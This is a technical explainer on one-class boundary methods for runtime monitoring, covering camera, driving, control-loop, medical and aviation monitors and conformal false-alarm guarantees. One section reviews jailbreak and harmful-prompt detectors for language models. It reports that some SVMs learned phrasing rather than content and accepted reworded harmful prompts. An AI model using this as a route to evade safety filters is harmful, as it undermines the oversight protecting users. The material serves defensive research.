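The pump's vibration records hold twenty numbers each. Suppose the plant also points a camera at the pump, and each image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is then a record of 150,528 numbers, and a Gaussian kernel applied directly to them works poorly.

### Raw pixels

The kernel depends only on the distance between two records, and in high dimensions most distances are nearly equal. If each of d numbers varies independently along a bell curve with unit variance, the squared distance between two records averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With the kernel width set to √d, this gives:

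| | Vibration record | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per record | 20 | 150,528 |
| Average squared distance | 40 | 301,056 |
| Standard deviation | 12.6 | 1,097 |
| Similarity within two standard deviations | 0.04 to 0.48 | 0.133 to 0.137 |

All the images are about equally similar to one another. A 10-by-10-pixel crack that shifts each colour value by one standard deviation adds about 300 to the squared distance, well within the ordinary variation.

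The values of neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so the effect is weaker than this, and Schölkopf and colleagues got useful results from digits of 256 pixels. But the distance between two images' pixel values is also a poor measure of how much their content differs. If someone nudges the camera, the pixels along every edge change even though the pump is fine.

The same crowding occurs in text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured 10,000 safe prompts in a 1,024-dimensional embedding. The prompts' distances from their average closely followed the pattern for 1,024 independent bell curves, where the typical distance is 32 and the standard deviation only 0.7. The prompts therefore form a thin shell with almost nothing in the middle. Plain distance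 from the average separated safe from toxic texts with an AUC of 73.3, while a distance that accounts for the features' spread and correlation reached 94.4. Plain distance, which the Gaussian kernel uses, therefore missed some of the useful information in the embedding.

The other obstacle is computation time, which grows with the training set when a method compares each new image with stored ones. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), a nearest-neighbour search over 8,160 road images of this size took about 2 seconds for each new image, while the simulated car's camera produced one every 0.05 seconds. A one-class SVM with a very small kernel width has the same problem, because it keeps nearly all its training images as support vectors.

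The usual remedy is to fit the boundary to features from a neural network, which are fewer than the pixels and more closely related to what the image shows. An engineer can fit an ordinary one-class SVM to features from an existing network, or train a network specifically for the boundary.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Ruff and colleagues took the second route in 2018 with Deep SVDD. *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) sets out its two versions. The soft-boundary version trains a network φ and a radius R to

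minimise νR² + (1/n) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

This is ν times the SVDD objective with C = 1/(νn), plus a penalty on large network weights. Unlike in SVDD, the feature map changes during training and the centre c stays fixed. At the best radius, ν again caps the share of training records outside the sphere.

The simpler one-class version drops the radius and pulls every record towards the centre:

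minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) × (sum of squared network weights).

Both versions score a new input by its squared distance from c.

Because the network's features are trained rather than fixed, it can reach a perfect score without learning anything about the data, a problem researchers call hypersphere collapse. For example, a network might have one weight and one bias, φ(x) = wx + b, with the centre at 1 and normal readings of 1 and 2. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 sends both readings to the centre, but it also sends a faulty reading of 10 there.

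Without the bias, and ignoring the weight penalty, the best weight is 0.6. The normal readings then map to 0.6 and 1.2, and the fault maps to 6, far from the centre. A weight of zero would map every reading to 0, one unit from the centre, so collapse no longer minimises the loss.

Deep SVDD therefore comes with three restrictions:

- The network has no bias terms.
- Its activation functions, which transform each neuron's output, are unbounded. A bounded one can saturate and give nearly the same output for every input, and the next layer can then use that output as a bias.
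- The centre stays fixed during training, as in Deep SAD. If training could move it, zero weights and a centre at zero would again give a perfect score.

*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) mistakenly reverses the second rule, stating that activations must be bounded. An engineer who followed that version would make collapse possible again.

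*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) offers two alternatives that allow biases and bounded activations. One trains the network to perform an additional task with injected noise. The other adds a penalty whenever the outputs for a batch of training records vary too little.

A network that avoids collapse can still learn a poor boundary. Training pulls outputs towards the centre but doesn't require them to fill the sphere evenly, and *Restricted Generative Projection* shows a case with a large empty space inside. A novel input that landed there would pass as normal. According to *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026), the centre and radius are usually set by rules of thumb rather than by the optimisation, and the resulting sphere can be far from the right one.

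### What remains of the support vectors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that the principle of learning a boundary around one class is the same whether the feature map is deep or shallow. With a deep feature map, though, the boundary mostly stops depending on a few training points. In the one-class version, every record, including those near the centre, affects the network's weights. In the soft-boundary version, only records outside the sphere affect the weights at any given step, but these records change during training, and the finished network stores none of them.

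This makes scoring fast, because the time it takes no longer depends on the number of training records. However, the engineer can no longer inspect the records that determine the boundary, and has to use held-out normal data instead of a count of support vectors to bound the false alarm rate.

Deep SVDD was at first only modestly more accurate than a one-class SVM. In their 2018 paper, Ruff and colleagues treated each class of image in turn as normal. Deep SVDD had an average AUC of 94.8 on handwritten digits, compared with 91.3 for the one-class SVM, but both averaged 64.8 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In their 2019 tests on tabular data, a tuned one-class SVM beat Deep SVDD on every dataset. By 2026, *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* was treating the original Deep SVDD as a method that needed fixing.

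### A monitor for simulated driving

Cai and Koutsoukos used Deep SVDD to monitor an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. They trained that network and the monitor on the same 8,160 images, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. They used another 2,040 images from the same conditions for calibration.

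For each new frame, the monitor computes the distance from the centre and finds the fraction p of calibration images that lie at least as far out. A single small p could be chance, so the monitor combines the last N frames into

M = ∫₀¹ Π ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε,

which becomes large only when many of the p-values are small. It raises an alarm when the logarithm of M exceeds a threshold. With a window of ten frames:

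| p-values in the window | log M |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Nine at 0.5 and one at 0.001 | −0.4 |
| All 0.01 | 19.0 |

With a threshold of 14, ten moderately odd frames trigger an alarm, but a single very odd one does not. If the odd frames have p-values of 0.01 and the rest have 0.5, nine of the ten must be odd to trigger the alarm, which is nearly half a second of video. This delays detection somewhat but reduces false alarms.

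They ran 200 episodes. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 and rose gradually above 20 in the other 92. They measured the delay from the moment the rain passed 20.

| Window | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 frames | 12 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.72 s |
| 10 frames | 14 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s |
| 10 frames | 15 | 0 of 108 | 1 of 92 | 0.91 s |
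| 20 frames | 17 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s |

At its initial speed, the car travels about 24 metres during a delay of 0.89 seconds. In one episode that Cai and Koutsoukos describe, heavy rain caused an error of almost 9 metres in the vision network's distance estimate, and the car crashed. They did not test whether an alarm would have prevented the crash.

These are very good results, but the researchers searched for thresholds that gave few false alarms and short delays, using some episodes with heavy rain. They note that normal data alone would be enough to set the thresholds, though novel episodes improve them. The test is also short, with 108 normal episodes of about 7 seconds each, or roughly 13 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 an hour, at 95 per cent confidence.

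A second test used real recordings from a Ford research vehicle. The normal data came from a drive in cloudy weather on freeways and bridges, and the novel data from sunny residential streets. Across six settings, the Deep SVDD monitor made no errors on 50 normal and 50 novel episodes of 20 seconds each, with average delays of 1.4 to 1.8 seconds. The weather and surroundings changed together, which made the task easier than detecting either change alone.

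The monitor took about 2.4 milliseconds per frame. Cai and Koutsoukos also tried a variational autoencoder, which made similarly few errors but took 15 to 65 milliseconds, depending on how many times it reconstructed each image. The slowest setting exceeded the braking system's 50-millisecond interval.

### A camera inside a control loop

Deep SVDD learns its own features, which may have little to do with those the monitored network uses, so it can raise alarms about changes that do not affect that network's output. *SAFE-OCC* (Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by taking features from the monitored network itself. Its setting is process control, where a camera and a neural network together act as a sensor and a controller acts on the readings.

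The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the vision network. Each of its filters responds to a particular visual pattern and produces a grid of values.
2. Reduce each grid to one number, such as its maximum.
3. Rescale these numbers to zero mean and unit variance.
4. Fit a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel to the results for the training images.

In the first case study, the network estimated the angle of a simulated pendulum. The researchers used about 5,400 training images and set ν to 0.0001, so νn was only 0.54 and the boundary could not leave out a single training image. They then simulated six kinds of disturbance. These are the percentages of images flagged by two versions of the monitor, one using the network's first block of layers and the other its last:

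| Test images | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed (false alarms) | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Blurred | 100 | 0 |
| Partly blocked | 74.6 | 100 |
| Camera shifted | 74.9 | 96.4 |
| Fog, noise or splatter | 100 | 100 |

Blurring destroys the fine detail that early layers respond to but leaves intact the larger shapes that later layers respond to. Running both versions and accepting an alarm from either would catch all the blurred and blocked images, with a false alarm rate of at most 4.2 per cent. The last block's failure on blurred images is less serious than it looks, because the sensor still worked fairly well on them, with an average error equivalent to about 9 degrees, compared with more than 60 for blocked images.

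Pulsipher and colleagues got more worrying results when they trained six more sensors, each on the original images plus one kind of disturbance, which then counted as normal. For the sensor trained on blocked images, the two versions flagged only 11.7 and 38.1 per cent of images from a shifted camera. Even together they missed at least half, while the sensor's average error was equivalent to about 57 degrees. Some of its training images hid the pendulum completely. The researchers attribute a similar failure on blurred inputs to such images and recommend excluding them. Images from which nobody could read the angle do not belong in the normal data, because they can loosen the boundary for unrelated disturbances.

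The boundary was trained without known outliers, but the features were chosen using them. Pulsipher and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer, reduction and scaling against all six disturbances before choosing these two. The choice matters a great deal, as one first-block combination flagged 1.3 per cent of splattered images without rescaling and 100 per cent with it.

In the second case study, the camera helped a controller balance a pole on a moving cart. The 45,540 training images included clear and foggy scenes. In a clear run and one with fog from step 150, the controller kept the pole up and the novelty score stayed below the threshold. When splatter or a blockage appeared at step 150, the score crossed the threshold, but the pole fell because nothing in the simulation acted on the alarm. There was only one run of each kind, and the paper does not report how long detection took.

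SAFE-OCC classifies each image separately. At ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 1.4 per cent means a false alarm about every seven seconds. Pulsipher and colleagues suggest relaxing the threshold slightly, which would reduce false alarms but miss more novel images. A plant could instead combine SAFE-OCC's features with a test over successive frames, like that of Cai and Koutsoukos.

A monitor on a network's hidden layers can work without a kernel. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) divide the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. These ranges form a box, and the monitor accepts an input only if all its neuron values fall within one of the boxes for the predicted class. For a layer of 100 neurons, each box takes 200 numbers to store. Like a hard support vector boundary, a box depends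 only on extreme training records, so one contaminated record can stretch it.

### Prompts to language models

Ganguly and colleagues use a one-class SVM to screen prompts for language models, assuming that harmful prompts differ from ordinary ones. They trained it only on safe prompts, about 40,000 from the public collections Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three text encoders turn each prompt into embeddings. For each encoder, the system computes four numbers that describe where the prompt sits relative to its neighbours, such as how many safe prompts have it in their immediate neighbourhood. This gives the SVM twelve features instead of thousands.

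The table shows the percentage of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones. Random guessing would flag 95 per cent of them. The last column gives the lowest figure among the specialised safety models and commercial filters compared.

| Harmful test set | One-class SVM | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5 | 10.7 |
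| AdvBench | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4 | 66.9 |
| HarmBench | 58.5 | 36.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| XSTest | 87.6 | 73.8 |

The one-class SVM was excellent on the two sets of abusive posts and poor on several sets of harmful requests. One likely reason is that the safe prompts are mostly instructions and questions, so a social media post looks unusual whether or not it is abusive, while a harmful request phrased as a polite question looks much like the normal data. The monitor also did very well on policy violations about computer code and human resources, with AUCs above 99. But the safe prompts in that test were general, so the scores do not show whether the monitor would accept harmless questions on those subjects.

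Two features of the evaluation probably make the method look better than it would in use. First, the threshold that catches 95 per cent of harmful prompts differs between test sets, and finding it requires harmful prompts, which the operators of a deployed monitor may not have. Second, two of the four neighbourhood measures depend on the other prompts in the same test batch, so a harmful prompt could score differently among similar prompts than in ordinary traffic.

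Ganguly and colleagues built the monitor into a language-model server and found that checking the output every 20 tokens (word fragments) increased the running time by only 1.5 to 6 per cent.

### Classifiers trained on labelled prompts

Other researchers train ordinary two-class support vector machines on a language model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. These classifiers need labelled examples of harmful prompts, and they can do very well on the kinds they were trained on. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) trained one with a Gaussian kernel on 94,320 prompts, including nine kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). When they tested new jailbreaks of the same nine kinds, 0.74 per cent of one kind succeeded and none of the other eight kinds did.

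Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, ran a much smaller study, with 240 prompts for one model and 400 for another. Their best Gaussian-kernel SVM had an F1 score of 94.2 per cent, but the score was about 77 per cent on some other layers. They split the prompts at random, so the test again measured performance on kinds of prompt that also appeared in training.

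An SVM that detects harmful prompts from one collection can miss most of those from another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVMs on the activations of seven language models, using safe prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two collections. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was at least 98.8 per cent. The SVMs caught only 0 to 30.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 per cent of those in AdvBench, neither of which was used in training. They also flagged 5 to 21 per cent of the harmless prompts in Dolly as harmful.

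To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The SVMs still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these prompts, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the SVMs accepted most of them. The SVMs had learned the phrasing typical of the harmful collections more than the dangerous content.

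The closest comparison between two-class and one-class SVMs is on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues' best two-class SVM caught 43.4 per cent of AdvBench prompts while flagging 16 per cent of Dolly prompts. Ganguly and colleagues' one-class SVM caught 95 per cent while flagging 17.3 per cent of safe prompts. This large difference favours training on normal data alone, but the conditions were not equal. The one-class SVM's training data included Dolly, which was new to the two-class SVM, and Ganguly and colleagues set their threshold using AdvBench itself. The two monitors also used different features. On HarmBench, neither approach performed well enough for practical use. The two-class SVMs missed at least 69.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, and the one-class SVM could catch 95 per cent only by flagging more than half of the safe ones.

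## What can a safety monitor built on such a boundary promise?

An operator with no harmful prompts to test on can still set a threshold by split-conformal calibration, which uses only held-out normal data. This calibration's guarantee about false alarms holds regardless of the boundary's quality.

### A guaranteed false alarm rate

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat the one-class method as a black box that gives each input a score, with lower scores for stranger inputs. Suppose the plant chooses its settings and fits the boundary using 37,500 records, then scores the 12,500 it held back for calibration. It checks each new reading in three steps:

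1. Count the calibration scores that are no higher than the reading's own.
2. Add 1 and divide by 12,501. The result is the reading's p-value.
3. Flag the reading if its p-value is 0.01 or less.

If 49 calibration records score as low as the new reading or lower, its p-value is 50/12,501, or 0.004, and the monitor flags it.

The guarantee requires the new normal reading to be exchangeable with the calibration records, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new reading's rank among the scores is then equally likely to be anything from 1 to 12,501, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This holds even if the score is useless for detecting faults. A monitor that scored every reading at random would flag about 1 per cent of normal readings and only 1 per cent of faults.

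The 1 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that the plant might have collected. For a single calibration set, the true false alarm rate follows a beta distribution, which gives these ranges for a target of 1 per cent:

| Calibration records | Central 95% range of the true false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,600 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 12,500 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values for users who want a guarantee that holds for their particular calibration set. With 1,000 calibration records and 90 per cent confidence, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 rises to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. Fewer inputs then fall below a given threshold, so a monitor with this stronger guarantee detects fewer outliers.

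Known outliers can make the test more powerful. In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) use them to re-weight the p-values and to pick the most powerful model from a collection of one-class and two-class classifiers. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) describes how Liang and colleagues train one set of one-class classifiers on normal data and another on the known outliers, then select models by how well they separate the two groups.

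Training the boundary with known outliers makes a fault easier to detect if it resembles them. A fault that resembles neither the known outliers nor the normal records may become harder to detect, because its difference from the known outliers makes the monitor less likely to flag it. Training with or without known outliers does not bound the miss rate for unforeseen inputs, because the training data contains no examples of them.

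### How many alarms are real?

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, that means 1,080 false alarms an hour. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is novel and the monitor catches 90 per cent of novel frames. Each hour then has about 11 novel frames, and the monitor catches about 10 of them:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
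|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 47% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer novel frames too.

Bates and colleagues show how to control the share of false alarms among all alarms, known as the false discovery rate. The user collects a batch of m inputs, sorts their p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the target share. The monitor then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. They prove that this keeps the share of false alarms at or below α on average, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration records.

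Limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, can require a lot of calibration data. If a batch of 10,000 frames contains one novel frame and the target rate is 10 per cent, that frame needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less to trigger an alarm by itself. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration frames, so the user needs at least 99,999 calibration frames. That is less than an hour of video at 30 frames per second, but neighbouring frames are so similar that an hour contains far fewer independent examples.

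The driving monitor avoided most false alarms by waiting for a run of odd frames. Tests that combine p-values from several inputs in this way need care, because an unlucky calibration set shifts all the p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that this can greatly raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, and they give a correction. With three times as many test inputs as calibration records, a nominal rate of 5 per cent becomes 20.5 per cent. The effect is negligible for ten frames tested against 2,040 calibration images, but if the plant combined a year's 50,000 readings in one test against 12,500 calibration records, the uncorrected rate would be about 23 per cent.

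The miss rate needs separate evidence. If the true miss rate for some kind of outlier were 1 per cent, the chance of catching all of 300 independent examples would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. Catching all 300 therefore puts the miss rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. The limit applies only to the kind of outlier tested, so 300 examples of fog do not limit the miss rate for a cracked lens.

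### Novel inputs and unsafe inputs

A monitor that detected every novel input could still let dangerous errors through. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between inputs that differ from the training data and inputs that the monitored network gets wrong. A network can handle some novel inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones.

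In one example, a network classified 93.7 per cent of the original photographs correctly, and 80.4 per cent after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two. Suppose a system receives 100 images of each kind, and a perfect novelty detector rejects all the brightened ones. The detector would stop about 20 errors but also discard about 80 correct answers, and about 6 errors on the original images would still get through.

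To measure the effect more widely, they simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels of the test images. They combined two networks with 27 test sets, which covered new classes of object, changes such as blur and brightness, and deliberate attacks. Even for new classes, where the network must get every rejected input wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors. For the other kinds of novelty, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

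Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. They say this is easy to measure because benchmark images come with correct answers. An engineer can also measure it on any labelled test set. But the result still depends on which errors that set contains, so unforeseen inputs pose the same difficulty here as they do with known outliers.

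Their results also affect the choice of normal data. Monitors are usually fitted to all of the network's training data, including examples that the network gets wrong. When they left those examples out, a simple version of Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor caught 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct. It is also simple to leave them out when fitting a one-class support vector boundary, and doing so could matter more there if the misclassified examples are at the edge of the data and become support vectors.

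### Three monitors on a runway approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles.
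- An image monitor checks whether brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges are within the usual range for the training images.
- A network monitor checks whether the network's internal values are within boxes drawn around those from correct detections.

None of the three is a support vector boundary, but the image monitor has the same purpose, and a one-class SVM could replace it.

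The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place or drew its box too inaccurately. Every column gives percentages of the test images except the last, which gives percentages that can be calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
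|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

The network made errors on 20.2 per cent of all the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would catch an error in about 20 per cent of its rejections. The operating-conditions and image monitors barely improved on that. The network monitor did much better, probably because it used information about how the network had processed the image. Together, the three stopped almost half the errors but also rejected nearly 40 per cent of the images that the network had handled correctly.

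The image monitor also shows how a false alarm rate can rise on new data. Dario and colleagues give 1 per cent as an example cut-off for each property. If they used it at both ends of all four ranges, at most about 8 per cent of images like the training ones should fail the check. The monitor rejected 19.1 per cent of the test images. The test runways were new and some of the images were outside the operating conditions, so the test images were not exchangeable with the training images.

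In a second experiment, they corrupted the test images. The image monitor's results varied enormously with the type of corruption:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

The monitor's performance varied with the type of image corruption, so a test on noise alone would have overstated its reliability. With heavy noise, it rejected every image, which was reasonable because the network failed on most of them. With fog, it stopped most of the errors, but three quarters of its rejections were unnecessary. It missed 85 per cent of the errors caused by frosted blur, perhaps because that corruption left the four image properties within their usual ranges.

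Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems. They found that only 64 per cent of the original training images met the stated operating conditions, and they removed the rest before training. A boundary fitted to the unfiltered images would have classified many unsuitable conditions as normal.

### Patients just outside the normal range

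A medical diagnostic system can become less accurate when its patient population changes. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (Jones and Farrow, 2025) proposes fitting a one-class SVM to the system's training data, then using it to check each new patient.

The experiment used a public set of 569 breast tumour records, 357 benign and 212 malignant. Removing strongly correlated measurements left 21 per record. Adding 145 artificial malignant records, made by interpolating between real ones, balanced the two classes. The SVM had a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.01, so at most 7 of the 714 training records could lie outside the boundary.

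To simulate drift, they took the records with the largest and smallest average cell-nucleus radius and moved that measurement another 0.4 standard deviations outward. They then generated 10,000 records around these two points at each of three noise levels:

| Noise, as a share of the standard deviation | Drifted records accepted as normal | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 0.27% |
| 10% | 486 | 4.86% |
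| 30% | 851 | 8.51% |

The miss rate rose more than thirtyfold, although the centres of the two groups did not move. Jones and Farrow had predicted a rise, because more widely scattered records overlap more with the normal data, and they regard the result as evidence that the SVM is sensitive to drift. It is better evidence of how much a miss rate depends on the simulated outliers, since different centres or a different kind of noise would have given different figures. Jones and Farrow also acknowledge that subtler shifts would be harder to detect.

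Without a reported false alarm rate on held-out patients, we cannot tell how many false alarms accompany the low miss rates. Setting ν = 0.01 limits rejections only among the training records, so it does not guarantee a low false alarm rate on new patients.

Drift can be easier to detect in a group than in individuals. If the SVM has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and checks 1,000 patients, it should flag about 10 with no drift, give or take 3. If 2 per cent of the patients come from the drifted group with the most noise, it should flag about 28, which is a clear warning even though it misses some of the drifted patients.

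Some drift would not raise the number of flags. If a clinic began to see mostly malignant tumours, each patient could still resemble the training data, so the SVM would accept them all. But the change in the share of patients with each diagnosis can make a diagnostic system's predicted risks wrong.

### A kernel on every normal record

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, designed their description of operating conditions with certification in mind. It keeps all distinguishable normal records instead of selecting support vectors:

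1. Set aside some normal records at random for calibration.
2. Merge the remaining records that the recording equipment cannot tell apart.
3. Place a Gaussian kernel on each record that is left. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record, and isolated records get narrower kernels.
4. Combine the kernels into an affinity, A(x) = 1 − Π(1 − kᵢ(x)), where kᵢ(x) is the value of record i's kernel at x. The affinity is close to 1 if any kernel is close to 1 or if many overlap.
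5. If there are known outliers, find the one with the highest affinity. If that affinity exceeds a chosen limit ξ, shrink the kernel that contributes most there by a fixed factor. Repeat until no known outlier exceeds ξ.
6. Set the acceptance threshold by conformal calibration on the records from the first step, and check that it is higher than ξ.

For the pump readings 0, 1, 2 and 3, the default settings give every kernel a variance of 0.51 and the point 2.5 an affinity of 0.96. If 2.5 is a known outlier, ξ is 0.1 and each step halves a kernel's variance, the method takes four steps for each of the kernels at 2 and 3 and one step for the kernel at 1. This lowers the affinity at 2.5 to 0.05.

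The affinity also falls to about 0.1 at 2.4 and 2.6, so the method excludes a small area around the outlier, whereas SVDD puts its boundary exactly through the outlier. But a kernel shrinks on every side, so the affinity at 3.5, on the other side of the normal reading 3, drops from 0.81 to 0.02 although nobody has seen a fault there.

Christensen and colleagues prove that the shrinking always ends. As a kernel narrows, its value at any outlier falls towards zero, provided no outlier coincides with a normal record. Once that value is small enough at every outlier, the method never needs to select the kernel again. In 72 test configurations, at most 5 per cent of the held-out normal points that passed before the adjustment were rejected after it.

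They also compared the method with standard one-class methods on artificial regions whose true boundaries they knew. Each method learned from 1,000 normal points. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Cut-off square | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
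| One-class SVM | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The one-class SVM was slightly better than their method on three of the five regions and far worse on the ring and the banana. Its low scores probably reflect how they chose its settings. They tried nine combinations of ν and kernel width and kept the one that put the training points farthest inside the boundary on average, which may favour loose boundaries. On the banana, the SVM did about as well as the convex hull, which also covers the empty space inside the curve. The comparison therefore shows the danger of a poor tuning rule more clearly than any weakness in the SVM. Their method did not lead on any of the five regions, and they do not claim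 that it estimates densities better than the others.

On artificial data, the conformal step kept average false alarm rates within about half a percentage point of the targets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

Such a guarantee covers only new records from the same source as the calibration records. In the aircraft collision avoidance tests, with a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the method accepted only 59 per cent of the test points within the permitted conditions for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted range, so an aircraft that entered one of those parts would trigger alarms despite flying within its limits.

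Keeping every record makes the method slower than one that stores only support vectors. With 600,000 records in five dimensions, checking 10,000 inputs took 3.17 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Using only the 512 nearest kernels for each input cut that to 1.52 seconds but changed 3.2 per cent of the decisions.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed a new version in June 2026. Christensen and colleagues match their method to selected objectives in it, and much of the comparison would also apply to a one-class SVM:

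| What EASA asks of the applicant | What a fitted boundary can contribute | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define the parameters of the operating conditions | A precise test of whether an input is within the recorded conditions | How these parameters relate to the conditions for the whole aircraft |
| State and verify the requirements for the data | Low scores that reveal gaps in the records | Whether the data are correct and complete |
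| Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | A fit that anyone can repeat from the same data | The effects of wrong labels and changed conditions |
| Set measures, targets and review periods for use in service | A score and a threshold | The safety targets and how often to review them |
| Warn users about unsafe conditions in time to act | A trigger for the warning | Whether the condition is unsafe and the warning arrives soon enough |

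They say this shows possible contributions but does not establish compliance. They describe the fitted region as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety case for the pump's monitor would need separate claims about false alarms, missed faults and what happens after an alarm. Calibration supports the claim about false alarms, and tests on each recorded kind of fault support claims about misses of that kind. For unforeseen faults, the engineer needs an argument from the physics of the pump, such as a reason why any serious fault must change the vibration. The engineer must also show that an alarm leads to a safe outcome, because alarms did not do so in SAFE-OCC's pole-balancing simulation.

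Simple rules can be easier to defend than a learned boundary. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to verify and certify rule-based checks on operating conditions. If a pump must never run above a certain temperature, a direct limit on temperature is better evidence of safety than a learned boundary that happens to exclude hot readings.

### When the plant changes

After a change such as a new impeller, the promised false alarm rate no longer applies. Operators may notice a sudden rise in alarms, but a change that moves readings further inside the boundary would produce fewer alarms and could hide later faults.

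Refitting the boundary to new records restores the false alarm guarantee only if the plant also sets aside new calibration records. The engineer also has to rerun earlier fault tests, because the new boundary may accept faults that the old one rejected. Christensen and colleagues leave controlled, certifiable updates of their region to future work.

If the plant refits the monitor only on records it accepted, each refit removes the rarest 1 per cent of normal running. After twelve monthly refits, the boundary would cover only about 89 per cent of the original range of normal readings. If the plant keeps every record, readings from a slowly wearing seal can become part of the normal data. Somebody therefore has to examine the flagged records and decide which ones are normal.

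Unnoticed faults in the calibration records also make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose 250 of the 12,500 calibration records come from one such fault and score lower than all the healthy ones. With a false-alarm target of 1 per cent, the threshold falls in the middle of the faulty scores. The monitor would then miss about half of all repeats of that fault, even though its false-alarm rate would improve to almost zero.
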